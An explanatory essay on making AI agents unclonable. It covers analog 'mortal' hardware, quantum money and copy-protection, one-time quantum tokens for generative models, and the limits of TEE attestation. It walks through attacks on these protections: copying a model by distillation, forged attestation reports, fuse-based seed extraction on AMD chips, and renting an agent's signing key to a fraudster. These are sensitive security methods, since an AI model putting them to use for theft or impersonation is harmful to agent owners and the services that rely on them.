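An agent on mortal hardware would be unclonable if nobody holding the device could produce two working copies of the agent. Copying its settings to another chip fails, for the reasons above. But an attacker could measure both chips and correct for their differences, or measure only the first and simulate it on a digital computer. The simulation would use more energy, but it would be an ordinary program that could be copied. Either attack would take extremely fine measurements of very many components. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) considers such measurements infeasible for PUFs today but warns that the techniques may improve.

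How well a mortal network resists copying depends on how much it relies on the quirks of its hardware. The 2025 attack broke a memristor network whose weights had only two possible values. Binary weights tolerate variation between components, but a thief only has to tell whether each one is high or low. Engineers who want reliable chips have good reasons to use binary weights, just as makers of SRAM PUFs had good reasons to make theirs robust.

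An attacker who copies the agent by distillation doesn't need to measure anything. Arbiter PUFs were learnable even though a PUF's responses have to look random to be useful. A useful agent's answers follow patterns that make sense, which should make it easier to imitate for its size, though a large model has vastly more to learn than an arbiter PUF's 65 numbers. The copy also doesn't have to be perfect, because analog chips are noisy. The original won't answer in exactly the same way twice, and a copy that stays within that variation would be hard to tell apart by its answers.

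Hinton's design depends on this kind of copying, since knowledge can outlast the hardware only if it is taught to a newer computer. If teaching works well, the owner can teach two successors instead of one, and so can a thief who has the device. If it works badly, the agent is harder to steal, but its owner will lose most of it when the chip fails. The owner has some advantage over an outsider, because the owner can spend years on the teaching and, like a company that hosts an ordinary model, can cut off a stranger who asks too many questions.

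Mortal hardware would also protect only the weights, so an infostealer could still take the agent's memory files and passwords.

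## Quantum states that cannot be cloned

If quantum mechanics is correct, no instrument, however good, can copy an unknown quantum state. This protection is stronger than that of a PUF or an analog neural network, which resists copying because nobody can yet measure it finely enough, a limit that better instruments may remove.

### The no-cloning theorem

A *qubit* is the smallest unit of quantum information, such as the polarization of one photon. We can draw its state as an arrow of length 1. The arrow for 0 points right and the arrow for 1 points up. The arrow for + points halfway between them, and the arrow for − points 45 degrees below the arrow for 0.

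To measure a qubit, we choose a pair of perpendicular arrows, either 0 and 1 or + and −. A qubit in state 0 always gives the result 0 when measured with the first pair, but with the second it gives + or − at random and stays in whichever state came up. Someone who picks the wrong pair destroys the original state without learning anything about it.

The *inner product* of two states measures how much they overlap. For these arrows it is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 for identical states, 0 for perpendicular ones, and about 0.71 for 0 and +. The proof uses the fact that no physical process in an isolated system changes the inner product of two states, and that we find the inner product for a system with several parts by multiplying the inner products of the parts.

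Suppose a machine could copy both state a and state b, whose inner product is c. It starts with the original and a blank qubit. The blank is the same in both cases, so the inner product at the start is c × 1, or c. At the end there are two qubits in state a or two in state b, with an inner product of c × c. The process can't have changed the inner product, so

c = c²

and c must be 0 or 1. A machine can therefore copy two different states only if they are perpendicular. It can't copy both 0 and +, because 0.71 is not equal to 0.5. It doesn't help if the machine's own parts end up in different states, since that can only make the right-hand side smaller.

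For ordinary data, c is 0, so a memory file stored in qubits as a row of 0s and 1s is as easy to copy as the same file on a disk. The theorem also doesn't stop anyone from moving a state, or from making copies of it if they know which state it is.

The no-cloning theorem alone doesn't make a product secure. *Unconditional Unclonable Encryption* (Ananth, Ragavan and Sahai, 2026) points out that the theorem rules out a general method for making two exact copies, but a pirate needs only two objects that both still work.

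### Quantum money

Stephen Wiesner found the first use for unclonable states around 1970. In his scheme, each banknote carries a serial number and n qubits. The bank randomly sets each qubit to one of four states (0, 1, + or −) and records the states in a secret database. *Uncloneable Cryptography* (Sattath, 2022) gives the example of note number 9, with the states 1, −, +, −, 0. To check a note, the bank measures each qubit in the basis that matches its recorded state, either 0/1 or +/−, which leaves a genuine note unchanged.

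A counterfeiter doesn't know the right pairs. One approach is to guess a pair for each qubit, measure the qubit using that pair, and prepare two new qubits in the resulting state. Half the time the guess is right and both copies pass. When it is wrong, each copy passes with probability 1/2, so both pass with probability 1/4. The chance that both copies of a qubit pass is therefore 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4, or 5/8.

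Cleverer methods do better, but Molina, Vidick and Watrous (2012) proved in *Optimal counterfeiting attacks and generalizations for Wiesner's quantum money* that no method can succeed with probability above 3/4 per qubit, or (3/4)^n for a note of n qubits. For 100 qubits, that limit is about 3 in 10 trillion, and a faster computer doesn't raise it.

In the original scheme, the holder has to send the qubits to the bank. Molina and colleagues also analyzed a version in which the bank and the holder exchange only ordinary messages. In that version, the counterfeiter's best chance against a note of n qubits rises to (3/4 + √2/8)^n. This is about 1 in 2,000 for 100 qubits, and a note needs about 380 qubits to be as safe as a 100-qubit note in the original scheme.

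The bank also has to be careful about returning notes. *An adaptive attack on Wiesner's quantum money* (Nagaj, Sattath and colleagues, 2014) considers a bank that destroys invalid notes and returns valid ones. A counterfeiter can link one qubit of a note very weakly to a qubit of their own and submit the note. The note almost always passes, and the check resets it to its original state. After many rounds, the counterfeiter's qubit reveals the state of the note's qubit. Nagaj and colleagues concluded that the bank must issue a fresh note after every check.

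Shops can't check these notes themselves, because checking requires the bank's database, and anyone who has it could forge notes. Researchers have looked for *public* quantum money, which everyone can check but only the bank can make. When Sattath reviewed the field in 2022, no such scheme had a security proof based on standard assumptions.

### A token that signs once

A quantum state can represent money, or it can give its holder the right to sign one message. In Sattath's example, Alice goes on vacation and wants Bob to be able to sign a single message for her. If she lends him an ordinary key, he can keep a copy of it and sign as many messages as he likes.

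The usual construction hides a secret list of bit strings in the state. Take strings of four bits and the list

A = {0000, 1010, 0111, 1101}

This list is a *subspace*, meaning that if we compare any two of its strings and write a 1 wherever they differ, the result is also on the list. Every subspace has a partner, containing the strings that share an even number of 1s with each string in A. Here the partner is

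B = {0000, 0101, 1011, 1110}

The token is four qubits in an equal *superposition* of the strings in A, a single state that combines all four strings. If Bob measures every qubit with the pair 0 and 1, he gets a random string from A. If he measures with + and − instead, and reads + as 0 and − as 1, he gets a random string from B. A string from A counts as a signature on the bit 0, and a string from B counts as a signature on the bit 1. The string 0000 is on both lists, so it doesn't count. Either measurement destroys the superposition, so Bob can't get both signatures.

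With four qubits he could guess the other one. With 256 qubits, each list contains 2^128 of the 2^256 possible strings, so a guess succeeds about once in 2^128 tries. Ben-David and Sattath proved that this kind of token is secure even against an attacker with unlimited computing power, provided the attacker can test only a limited number of strings against the lists. To sign a longer message, Bob hashes it and uses one token for each bit of the hash. The signature is ordinary data that Alice's bank can check on an ordinary computer.

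### Copy-protection as a game

Aaronson's 2009 paper asked whether a whole program could be unclonable. In *quantum copy-protection*, the vendor encodes a program as a quantum state that the customer can run repeatedly but can't split into two working programs. Cryptographers define this with a game:

1. The vendor gives the quantum program to a pirate.
2. The pirate turns it into two parts and hands them to two accomplices, who can't communicate afterward. The parts may be *entangled*, so that measurements on them agree more closely than any ordinary objects could.
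3. Each accomplice receives an input to run.
4. The pirate wins if both accomplices give the right output.

The scheme is secure if the pirate's chance of winning is at most negligibly higher than it would be with one working program and one guess. If the output is a single unpredictable bit, that baseline chance is 1/2, because one accomplice can run the program while the other guesses.

It is hard to define when a stolen program "works". *New Approaches for Quantum Copy-Protection* (Aaronson, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes a pirate who splits a real program and a useless one between two accomplices, in a superposition of the two possible assignments. Each accomplice then gets the right answer at least half the time, although only one real program exists. A definition that tested the two halves separately would count this as piracy. The paper's definition applies a measurement to both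 halves at once to determine how well each performs.

Security can also depend on whether the accomplices get the same input. A television company broadcasts the same encrypted signal to all its subscribers, so two pirated decoders would have to handle the same input. *Decisional Monogamy-of-Entanglement for Coset States and Applications to Unclonable Cryptography* (Behera, Cakan and Goyal, 2026) proves that a decryption key can be secure when the accomplices get separate inputs and insecure when they get the same one. The paper proposes a stricter definition that implies all seven earlier ones for decryption keys.

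Every copy-protection scheme has to assume that some computation is too hard for a pirate, whereas Wiesner's money relies on physics alone. Aaronson pointed out that a pirate with unlimited computing power could search through all possible quantum states until one ran the program.

### Protection with an idealized black box

No scheme can protect a learnable program, because a customer can reconstruct it from its answers. Aaronson showed that this could be the only obstacle if everyone, including the pirate, has access to a certain *oracle*, a black box that they can use but not open. Aaronson's box performed quantum operations, and nobody knew how to replace it with a real program. The proof also covered only pirates who more than double the number of working copies.

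Aaronson, Liu and colleagues removed both restrictions in 2020. To protect a program f, the vendor chooses a random function H and gives the customer a signing token and two boxes. The first box takes an input x and a signature on 0, and returns H(x). The second takes x and a signature on 1, and returns f(x) scrambled with H(x). The customer combines the two outputs to get f(x). Both boxes compute ordinary functions, so a vendor could try to replace them with obfuscated programs.

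The customer needs both signatures, but the token can produce only one. The customer can get around this limit by never measuring the signature. They put the superposition of all valid signatures into a box and read only the answer. Every valid signature gives the same answer, so reading the answer reveals nothing about the signature and leaves the token intact. The customer can then reverse the computation and use the token again.

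Suppose a pirate has made two working programs from one token. Each program needs both boxes, so someone could run the first and intercept a signature on 0 on its way into a box, then run the second and intercept a signature on 1. That would give two signatures from one token, which is impossible. Most of the proof handles the case where the two programs are entangled, so that intercepting one signature spoils the other.

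This method requires a large quantum computer. The second box contains f, and if an obfuscated program replaces the box, the customer has to run the whole program on a superposition. That might be feasible one day for a signing key, but a language model with trillions of parameters would require a quantum computer vastly larger than any that exists.

### Unlearnable programs that nobody can protect

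Prabhanjan Ananth and Rolando La Placa proved in 2020 that without an idealized box, some unlearnable programs can't be copy-protected. Their counterexample resembles the one Barak and colleagues used against obfuscation. Someone who can only choose inputs and read outputs learns nothing useful about the program, but anyone with working code, even as a quantum state, can recover the original program as an ordinary file. The proof assumes that fully homomorphic encryption works for quantum computations and that *learning with errors* (LWE) is hard. LWE is the problem of finding secret numbers from many equations that each contain a small error.

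*A Note on Copy-Protection from Random Oracles* (Ananth and Kaleoglu, 2022) extends the result to protected programs that sometimes give wrong answers, under the same kind of assumptions. The usual fix for an unreliable program, running several copies and taking the majority answer, doesn't work here because a customer who receives several copies can give them to several people. Running an unreliable quantum program can also damage it. If it errs with probability ε, the damage after k runs can reach k√ε, so a program that is wrong 1% of the time may be useless after ten runs.

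These counterexamples are contrived, and they don't show that useful programs are impossible to protect. Aaronson, Liu and colleagues conjecture that protection is possible for any program that can carry a *watermark*, a mark that anyone can read but nobody can remove without breaking the program.

### Leasing, and detection instead of prevention

Ananth and La Placa also proposed a weaker goal, *secure software leasing*, in which a customer may be able to copy what the program does, but the vendor can detect the copying. Their construction works only for programs that reject almost every input, such as password checkers.

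Aaronson, Liu and colleagues built a related scheme for programs that can carry a watermark. The customer gets an ordinary program and a quantum banknote whose serial number is the program's watermark. An inspector checks that the note is valid and that its serial number matches the watermark. A pirate can copy the program but not the note, so passing off a second copy with a different note would require changing the watermark. The scheme assumes secure watermarking and public quantum money.

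This suits an agent more naturally than full copy-protection, because the program remains ordinary software that runs on ordinary hardware. But it works only if someone inspects the copy, and a thief can avoid inspection by running the stolen agent at home.

### Puncturable functions and the results of 2026

Since 2021 cryptographers have protected increasingly broad classes of programs without idealized boxes. Most of these programs are *puncturable*, meaning the vendor can make a version that works on every input except one and doesn't help anyone find the missing answer. Many cryptographic keys have this property, but an ordinary language model probably doesn't, because a model that has lost its answer to one question can usually work it out from its answers to similar ones.

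Nearly all these constructions assume *indistinguishability obfuscation* (iO). An iO method scrambles programs so that if two programs of the same size do the same thing, nobody can tell which of them a scrambled version came from. This is weaker than a virtual black box, and the impossibility proof by Barak and colleagues doesn't rule it out.

Çakan and Goyal (2025), in *How to Copy-Protect Malleable-Puncturable Cryptographic Functionalities Under Arbitrary Challenge Distributions*, extended copy protection to a class that includes puncturable programs and many others. They assume one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and a particularly strong form of iO. In their setting, the accomplices receive separately chosen inputs.

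In 2026, Behera and colleagues solved the harder version, in which both accomplices may get the same input. They assume iO and one-way functions to protect decryption keys, and iO and LWE to protect password checkers (programs that recognize a single password) and all puncturable functions. Aaronson had singled out password checkers in 2009 as a simple case worth protecting, but protecting them under the natural definition without an idealized box took 17 years. The central proof came partly from discussions with ChatGPT-5.6 Sol.

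In 2026, Ananth, Ragavan and Sahai proved another result, about *unclonable encryption*, without any computational assumption. In this kind of encryption, the encrypted message is a quantum state. If a thief without the key splits the state between two people, they can't both read the message, even if both later learn the key.

Their scheme encrypts one bit in n qubits. For each qubit, the key specifies one of three measurements or an instruction to ignore it, and the bit is the parity of the results (whether an odd number of them came out as 1). An earlier version with only two measurements failed because an attack on it succeeded about 85% of the time. With three, the probability that the two people are both right can't be noticeably above 1/2, and for 100 qubits the excess is less than one in a quadrillion. Software has checked the proof, and other researchers soon extended the method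 to messages of any length.

An owner could in principle back up an agent's memory this way so that a thief couldn't copy it. But the protection ends when anyone decrypts the backup, because the result is ordinary text that can be copied.

### One run of a generative model

A vendor who charges for each answer would prefer a program that works only once. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum achieved this with simple hardware devices that each gave out one of two keys. Gunn and Movassagh (2025), in *Quantum One-Time Protection of any Randomized Algorithm*, replaced the devices with quantum signing tokens. Their scheme covers programs that make random choices, including generative AI models:

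1. The vendor prepares a signing token for each bit of the input, each with its own secret subspace.
2. The vendor writes a program P that contains the model and the secret subspaces. P accepts an input and a signature on it. If the signature is wrong, P refuses to answer.
3. If the signature is right, P hashes the input and the signature together. It gives the result to the model as its source of randomness, which determines the words the model picks.
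4. The vendor obfuscates P and publishes it as an ordinary file.
5. The customer signs a prompt by measuring the tokens, then runs P on it.

P runs on an ordinary computer, and the quantum part stays the same size however large the model is. Customers can copy P freely, but they need a new set of tokens for each answer. They can use the tokens without contacting the vendor.

The third step prevents the customer from reusing the tokens. If P were deterministic, always giving the same answer to a prompt, a customer with a quantum computer could run it on the superposition of all valid signatures and read the answer. As in the scheme with two boxes, this would reveal nothing about the signature, so the customer could reverse the computation, recover the tokens and ask something else. The same attack works against any quantum state that lets someone run a deterministic program once, so limiting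 such a program to one run requires special hardware.

When the randomness depends on the signature, different signatures lead to different answers. Reading the answer then identifies the signature that produced it, so the superposition collapses as if the customer had measured it.

This works only if the answers vary enough. Gunn and Movassagh require high *min-entropy*, meaning that even the most likely answer must be very improbable. If that answer has probability 2^−τ and the customer runs P a total of q times, the central step of the proof fails with probability roughly q³ × 2^−τ. For a customer who can run P a trillion times, or about 2^40, this bound is meaningless unless τ is well above 120.

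A long story can easily contain that much randomness, but the answer to "What is the capital of France?" can't. The theorem requires it for every prompt the program accepts, so a chatbot that answers factual questions doesn't qualify. Adding a random number to each answer doesn't help, because the customer can read the answer without reading the number. Even with a story, a customer might read just one nearly certain fact about it and keep the tokens almost intact. Gunn and Movassagh's definition counts only complete answers, and they say they don't consider it final.

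The proof also treats the obfuscated program as a perfect black box and the hash as a perfectly random function. Real obfuscation can't turn every program into a perfect black box, so security for an actual model would be plausible but unproven.

### What a token could do for an agent

An agent's weights and memory remain ordinary data under all these schemes, so anyone who can read them can copy them. The unclonable part is a token that someone needs in order to use the agent, or that the agent needs in order to speak for its owner.

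The owner of the agent with €100 to spend could give it ten sets of signing tokens, each good for one payment of up to €10, and tell the bank how to check the signatures. If the machine's operator restores Monday's files, the agent forgets the purchases it has made since then, but it still can't reuse the tokens it used for them. If the operator starts a second instance, the two instances still have only ten payments between them.

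The finished signatures are ordinary data, so a shop could submit one twice. Each signed message therefore needs to include a payee and an order number, and the bank has to ignore repeats. But the agent can't pay two different shops with the same tokens, even if the shops are offline and never compare records. The counters and registries that limit an agent to one active instance can't prevent such double spending without some contact between the parties.

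A copy-protected signing key would be more convenient, because the agent could use it any number of times. It would resemble a key in a TPM, except that nobody could extract a second working key by opening the hardware.

Neither kind of token limits the agent to one instance. Two copies on one machine can take turns using the same signing key, just as ten copies could share one TPM in Drake's registry. The operator can also sell a token or use it without the agent's involvement. A thief can steal a token, but the owner then no longer has it and may notice, whereas copying a file leaves the original in place.

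The owner must also trust the issuer, who knows the secret subspace and can make any number of identical tokens. Sattath describes a *keyless* variant that would remove this problem. The issuer makes the token by a process that includes a measurement, and the random result becomes the token's public serial number. Repeating the process gives a different number, so not even the issuer can make two tokens with the same number. In 2022 the known constructions relied on an idealized oracle, had no security proof, or needed a type of hash function that nobody knew how to build.

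### Hardware in 2026

Wiesner's money needs only separate qubits and simple measurements, and versions of it tolerate some noise. The hidden-subspace token is more demanding because its qubits must be entangled. If an owner hashes each message to 256 bits and uses 256 qubits for each bit, one signature takes 65,536 qubits. Thoughtworks' *Anthropic's cryptography papers* reports that the largest quantum computers of 2026 have a few thousand error-prone qubits. The groups of 256 don't have to interact, so many small devices could hold them. A demonstration with weaker security could also use far fewer qubits.

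Storage is a bigger obstacle. In 2009 Aaronson wrote that qubits lasted a few seconds or at most minutes, and only in a laboratory. Physicists at Tsinghua University estimated in 2021 that a single trapped ion could keep its state for over an hour, but Thoughtworks describes current machines as holding a few fragile states for moments. Error correction can make states last longer, but it needs many physical qubits for each protected one.

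If quantum tokens don't last long, an agent that runs for months needs a steady supply of new ones. The issuer has to be in contact with the agent to deliver them, and could then count the agent's payments on an ordinary computer instead. A quantum token is therefore useful only if it lasts longer than the agent's periods out of contact. Most agents already need a connection to reach their model, so few would benefit from a token that lasts an hour.

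The obfuscated program in Gunn and Movassagh's scheme is even less practical than the tokens. In 2026 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, wrote that provably secure iO methods would take longer to run than the lifetime of the universe, according to the Turkish report *Vitalik Buterin gizli oylama için yeni bir kriptografi yolu önerdi*. Buterin thought that improvements might eventually cut this to a day on a powerful graphics card for vote-counting programs, which are tiny compared with a language model.

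A vendor could run the model in a TEE instead of obfuscating it. If the TEE accepts only ordinary bits, the customer has to measure the tokens before submitting a signature and can't reverse the computation. The limit of one run would then hold even for a deterministic program. The TEE also wouldn't need a counter to prevent rollback, because restoring its old state doesn't restore the customer's tokens. But anyone who broke into the TEE could still copy the model.

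### The autumn's results on lattices

LWE belongs to *lattice* cryptography, which uses problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. Practical systems usually use structured versions, Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, which add a repeating pattern to plain LWE's numbers to make keys smaller and computation faster.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by an unreleased Claude model, that solves certain structured problems much faster than earlier methods for large enough keys. It doesn't threaten the key sizes in use. IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* reports that the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, judged that even 2^1000 quantum operations would not come close to breaking the smallest standard keys. Other recent attacks on structured lattices need no quantum computer and take slightly less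 than exponential time. They build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard a basic logic problem is.

Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, according to the panel's statement, which thezvi quotes. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) adds that three of Anthropic's four papers increased the company's confidence in them. The results therefore leave most of the assumptions behind unclonable cryptography where they were:

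| Assumption | What relies on it | Effect of the autumn's results |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum mechanics alone | Wiesner's money and unclonable encryption | None |
| Plain LWE | Protection of puncturable functions and password checkers, and also the proofs that some programs can't be protected | No new attack, and somewhat more confidence |
| iO that resists quantum computers | Copy-protection without an idealized box | Depends on how someone builds the iO |
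| A perfect black box | The 2020 scheme for all unlearnable programs, and one-time tokens for generative models | None on the proofs, but a real replacement for the box could be affected |

The third row was already the weakest before the autumn, since Sattath noted in 2022 that nobody had built quantum-resistant iO from standard assumptions. Efficient iO could now be harder to achieve. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic's Lattice Papers* reports Buterin's view that the results affect the efficient forms of fully homomorphic encryption, which use structured lattices, but not a much slower form based on plain LWE. Designers who used the same structure to speed up obfuscation would take on the same risk.

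## Why it is hard to verify that no copy exists

An agent's weights, memory and keys are ordinary data, without the physical protection against copying that an unknown quantum token has. Anyone who has had access to them may have copied them. No examination of the original can prove a claim that no copy exists, though finding one copy would disprove it.

Copying an agent's files leaves the originals unchanged, bit for bit. If an operator copied them to a disk and then removed the disk, hashing the files, questioning the agent and searching the whole machine would give the same results as if no copy existed. Goyal and Raizes (2025) point out in *Proofs of No Intrusion* that this makes some laws hard to enforce. All 50 US states require prompt notice to people whose personal data a breach has affected, but nobody can reliably detect what an intruder copied.

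Records kept elsewhere can help reveal copying. A log may show that someone opened the files, and a network monitor may show a large transfer. But each covers only one way of copying, and an operator who controls the log can delete entries. A copy may also be detected when someone uses it, for example if it sends a signature counter value that the original has already used, but a copy that sits unused on a disk produces no such evidence.

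### Before, now and later

The statement that no copy exists usually combines three claims, which need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence for it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody made a copy before the protection began | A chip generated the secret and never released it | The chip's maker kept a record |
| Nobody can make a copy now | Attestation, custody of the machine, failed attacks | An undiscovered flaw, or a report from a different machine |
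| Nobody will be able to make a copy later | A security proof, or a plan for replacing keys | A new attack, or a leaked key that opens old encrypted copies |

The claim that no earlier copy exists is much easier to support for a key than for the rest of an agent, because a chip can create a key that has never existed anywhere else. A model's weights, however, come out of a training cluster as files, and an agent's memory has often been stored on an ordinary disk for months. Sealing those files now does not remove any backups made earlier.

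*Liquefaction* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) states that once someone has disclosed a key, nobody can ever prove that a protected program has exclusive possession of it. The owner can replace a disclosed key and have every service reject the old one. That doesn't work for memories or weights, because a thief wants their content, and re-encrypting the original doesn't change the thief's copy.

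Any claim that an agent's memory will remain impossible to copy is a forecast, because an operator who can't read the encrypted memory today can store it and wait for someone to find a flaw or leak the key. Owners also can't count on new hardware to solve this soon, since Sakurai considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for chips that resist the 2025 memory attacks.

### What attestation omits

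Attestation is the best evidence most owners can get about an agent's current state. A valid report identifies the chip and the software that started on it, but it doesn't show how many instances of the agent exist. Even if the report is flawless, a copy may be running on another machine.

An attestation report also doesn't cover a key's history. Anyone who reads the attested program's source code can confirm that the program generated its own key, if it did. But if the program accepted the key from outside, the report would look the same even if other copies of the key existed.

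The chip's maker may also hold secret keys. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* argues that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep root key material for every processor they ship, because they need it to set the processors up, though the post calls this speculative. If it is right, a government could order the chip maker to hand over a machine's keys and the cloud company to hand over the encrypted data. The post suggests the US could do this with national security letters, which are demands for records that forbid the recipient to tell the customer. The US government issued over 11,000 of them in 2023, for records of all kinds.

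An undiscovered flaw can undermine reports that owners have already accepted. AMD designed its attestation keys to limit this damage. Each chip hashes a permanent secret seed repeatedly to produce the key that signs its reports, with more hashes for older firmware. Nobody can run a hash backward, so an intruder who breaks into old firmware can't compute the key for newer firmware and pose as an updated machine.

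Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the seed itself from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation to support SEV-SNP. They needed control of the server's software and firmware but no physical tampering. They first ran their own code on the secure processor through a flaw that had no known exploits and that AMD had acknowledged in a 2021 bulletin without technical details. They then found that AMD had blocked reading of the chip's security fuses, which permanently store data such as keys, but had not properly blocked writing to them. This let them get the seed either by burning in their own public key, so that the chip accepted malicious firmware with a high version number, or by recovering the seed bit by bit. With the seed, they could forge reports for any firmware version.

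An owner who checked a Milan server in 2023 would have found nothing wrong. Shen and Qin's result doesn't show that anyone had stolen that server's seed, but the owner can no longer rule out a theft. A forged report from 2023 would have the same valid signature as a real one.

Some code can also run without appearing in the measurement. When a virtual machine starts, the host gives it tables that describe the hardware. The tables can contain small programs, which the machine's operating system runs with access to the machine's private memory. An attack called BadAML, published in 2025, uses these programs to read and change that memory. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Google publishes no signed reference values for the tables used in its cloud, so a customer has nothing to compare them with.

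Finally, a genuine report may come from a machine that isn't doing the work, like the borrowed GPU report in the TEE.fail tests.

### Why failed attacks are weak evidence

Vendors often point out that nobody has broken their product. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely past attackers were to succeed if a flaw existed.

Suppose an owner thinks there is a 50% chance that a chip has a serious flaw. A laboratory that would find such a flaw 20% of the time tests the chip and finds nothing. The chance of a flaw falls only to 44%. Ten such tests that found nothing would lower it to about 10% if they were independent, but laboratories use similar methods and tend to miss the same flaws. Some 80 evaluations missed the flaw behind EUCLEAK. If none of them could have detected it, their results gave no evidence that it was absent.

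Estimates of an attack's cost can mislead in the same way. Chuang and colleagues showed that a hobbyist could afford to attack the memory bus. Defenders of TEEs had argued that this required expensive equipment in a controlled laboratory. Probably few people test an attack that everyone considers expensive, so for years the lack of successful attacks may have reflected how few people tried.

The public record also leaves out successful attacks that were kept secret, such as when a thief extracts a key and uses it instead of publishing a paper as a researcher would. A failed attack is stronger evidence that a chip is secure if the tester had the chip, its full documentation, plenty of time and the promise of a large reward for success.

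### Keys for rent

Even an uncopied key may be under the control of several people. Its owner can let others use it without letting them see it, and Austgen and colleagues built a system, Liquefaction, that makes this practical:

1. A program in a TEE holds the secret key and a set of rules about who may use it, for what and when.
2. A renter pays and sends the program a message to sign.
3. The program checks the rules, signs the message and returns the signature.

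The trusted execution environment (TEE) removes the need for the renter and the owner to trust each other. The renter can't keep the key after the rental ends, and the owner can't use it in ways the rules forbid. An outsider sees only a valid signature from the usual key.

Austgen and colleagues demonstrated this with a *soulbound token*, a non-transferable blockchain record meant to tie a membership or qualification to one holder. During the rental, the token stays at the same address, but other people can use that address. The owner of an agent with a good reputation could similarly rent its signing key to a fraudster. Every check that the key was made in a certified chip and never left it would still succeed.

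The arrangement depends on the TEE. If either side breaks into it, that side can take the key and ignore the rules.

### Proofs of complete knowledge

In 2024 Kelkar and colleagues proposed the *proof of complete knowledge*, which shows that a single party has the whole key in readable form. Ordinary proofs of knowledge don't show this. *SPoCK* (D'Antona, Hoffmann and Pietrzak, 2026) explains that the key might be in a trusted execution environment (TEE) that limits its use, or that several parties might each have a share and compute the proof together.

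The method builds on a common kind of proof. The prover picks a random number r and commits to it by publishing a value computed from it. Given a challenge c, the prover answers with

s = r + c·d

where d is the secret key. One answer reveals nothing about d, because r is secret. But anyone who sees two answers with the same r can compute the key:

d = (s₁ − s₂) / (c₁ − c₂)

A proof of complete knowledge requires the prover to produce many such answers. The prover might, for example, have to find a challenge and answer whose hash begins with 40 zero bits, which takes about a trillion attempts. A TEE would be too slow for that much hashing, so it would have to send most of the answers to faster hardware outside. Whoever runs that hardware could compute the key from any two answers.

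All this assumes that a TEE, or a group computing on shares, can handle only a fraction of the hashes. Honest users have to do the same work, and earlier proposals suggested using outdated Bitcoin mining machines for it. D'Antona and colleagues reduce the burden by requiring the hashes to be computed in sequence. A group computing on shares has to exchange messages constantly, so a long sequence takes it a very long time. Far fewer hashes are therefore enough, and honest users may be able to compute them on ordinary computers. A second version also requires a lot of memory throughout the computation, to hinder TEEs. That requirement may have to be high, because server TEEs can already protect up to a terabyte of memory.

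A proof of complete knowledge doesn't show that only one person controls the key, because someone who has the whole key can give copies to friends. It also can't be combined with a key that never leaves its chip, since it works by showing that the prover could copy the key. A service therefore has to choose between the two. An election organizer worried about people renting out their votes might want the proof, while a bank worried about theft would want a key that can't leave its chip.

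### TEE_HEE, the agent that owned its accounts

On 29 October 2024 a group from Nous Research and Flashbots launched TEE_HEE, an agent that posted on X every 30 minutes. They locked its credentials in a TEE, as Liquefaction does, but for the opposite purpose. They wanted to prove that no human could post under the agent's name.

Their main difficulty was the past, because they had set up the accounts and knew the passwords. As Nous Research noted, people can't prove that they have forgotten something. The agent's program therefore had to lock its makers out. It ran in a virtual machine protected by Intel's TDX and took these steps:

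1. The developers gave the program the password for an email account at Cock.li, a provider that allows accounts with no recovery options. The program checked that the account had none and changed the password to one it had generated itself.
2. It logged in to X, changed that password too, and linked the X account to the email account. It removed any phone number and connected apps, and ended all other sessions.
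3. It obtained an access token that let it post.
4. It produced an attestation report containing the X account's name. The published source code creates such a report only after the password has changed.

The agent also had an Ethereum wallet, which was simpler because the program generated the wallet's key itself and no company can reset it.

An outsider checking the argument had to confirm that the report came from a genuine Intel chip, that the operating system had no back door, and that the virtual machine ran the published program. Phala's *TEE Meme Coin Community* explains how to do this for dstack, the toolkit that TEE_HEE used. It also reveals that nobody could yet rebuild the operating system exactly from its source code. In the report that Phala printed, two of the three registers meant to identify the initial system contain only zeros, and Phala doesn't explain why.

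The developers also couldn't publish the agent's configuration file, because it contained API keys. Phala instead supplied a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It proved that the secret file had the hash in the report and named the right program. The rest of the file remained hidden, including settings that could have changed how the program behaved.

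Even if every link held, the agent's independence depended on several other parties:

| Party | What it could do |
|---|---|
| Intel | Certify a false report |
| X | Post from the account or return it to the developers |
| Cock.li | Take over the email account and use it to reset the X password |
| OpenRouter, which passed the agent's questions to a language model | Replace the model's answers and so decide what the agent posted |
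| The developers | Switch off the machine |

The developers openly relied on OpenRouter to run the model faithfully. But OpenRouter had the power to choose the agent's words, so the claim fails under a strict definition of exclusive control. The developers also meant exclusive ownership to be temporary. Seven days after launch, the program was to print its passwords to a log so that they could recover the account.

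A year after the launch, TEE.fail (Chuang et al.) showed that someone with physical access to the hardware could forge reports for dstack applications. Phala had written that nobody could fake a report unless the TEE was broken, and that even hackers with physical access couldn't tamper with the agent. The attack doesn't show that TEE_HEE's developers cheated, and it seems unlikely that they had the necessary equipment in 2024. But someone who doubts them can no longer settle the question by checking Intel's signature. The skeptic also needs to know who could have opened the server and what that person did with it.

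### "Impossible to clone"

Many products now promise that nobody can copy an agent. To judge these promises, it helps to ask what is protected, against whom, since when, and who vouches for it.

UnikaNodes' *Hardware-Bound Agent Identity* advertises assistants that are "impossible to clone, move, or reverse-engineer". The product records a computer's processor serial number, a signature from its operating system and evidence from its secure enclave, then ties the agent's license to them. If someone copies the agent to another machine, the license becomes invalid and the agent stops.

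This mainly protects the agent's permission to run. The copied files still exist, and the copy stops only if its software enforces the license check. If a key in the security chip also encrypts the files, a thief who takes only the files will struggle to use them. The machine's operator is much harder to stop, because they can bypass the license check and read the agent's memory while the agent is using it.

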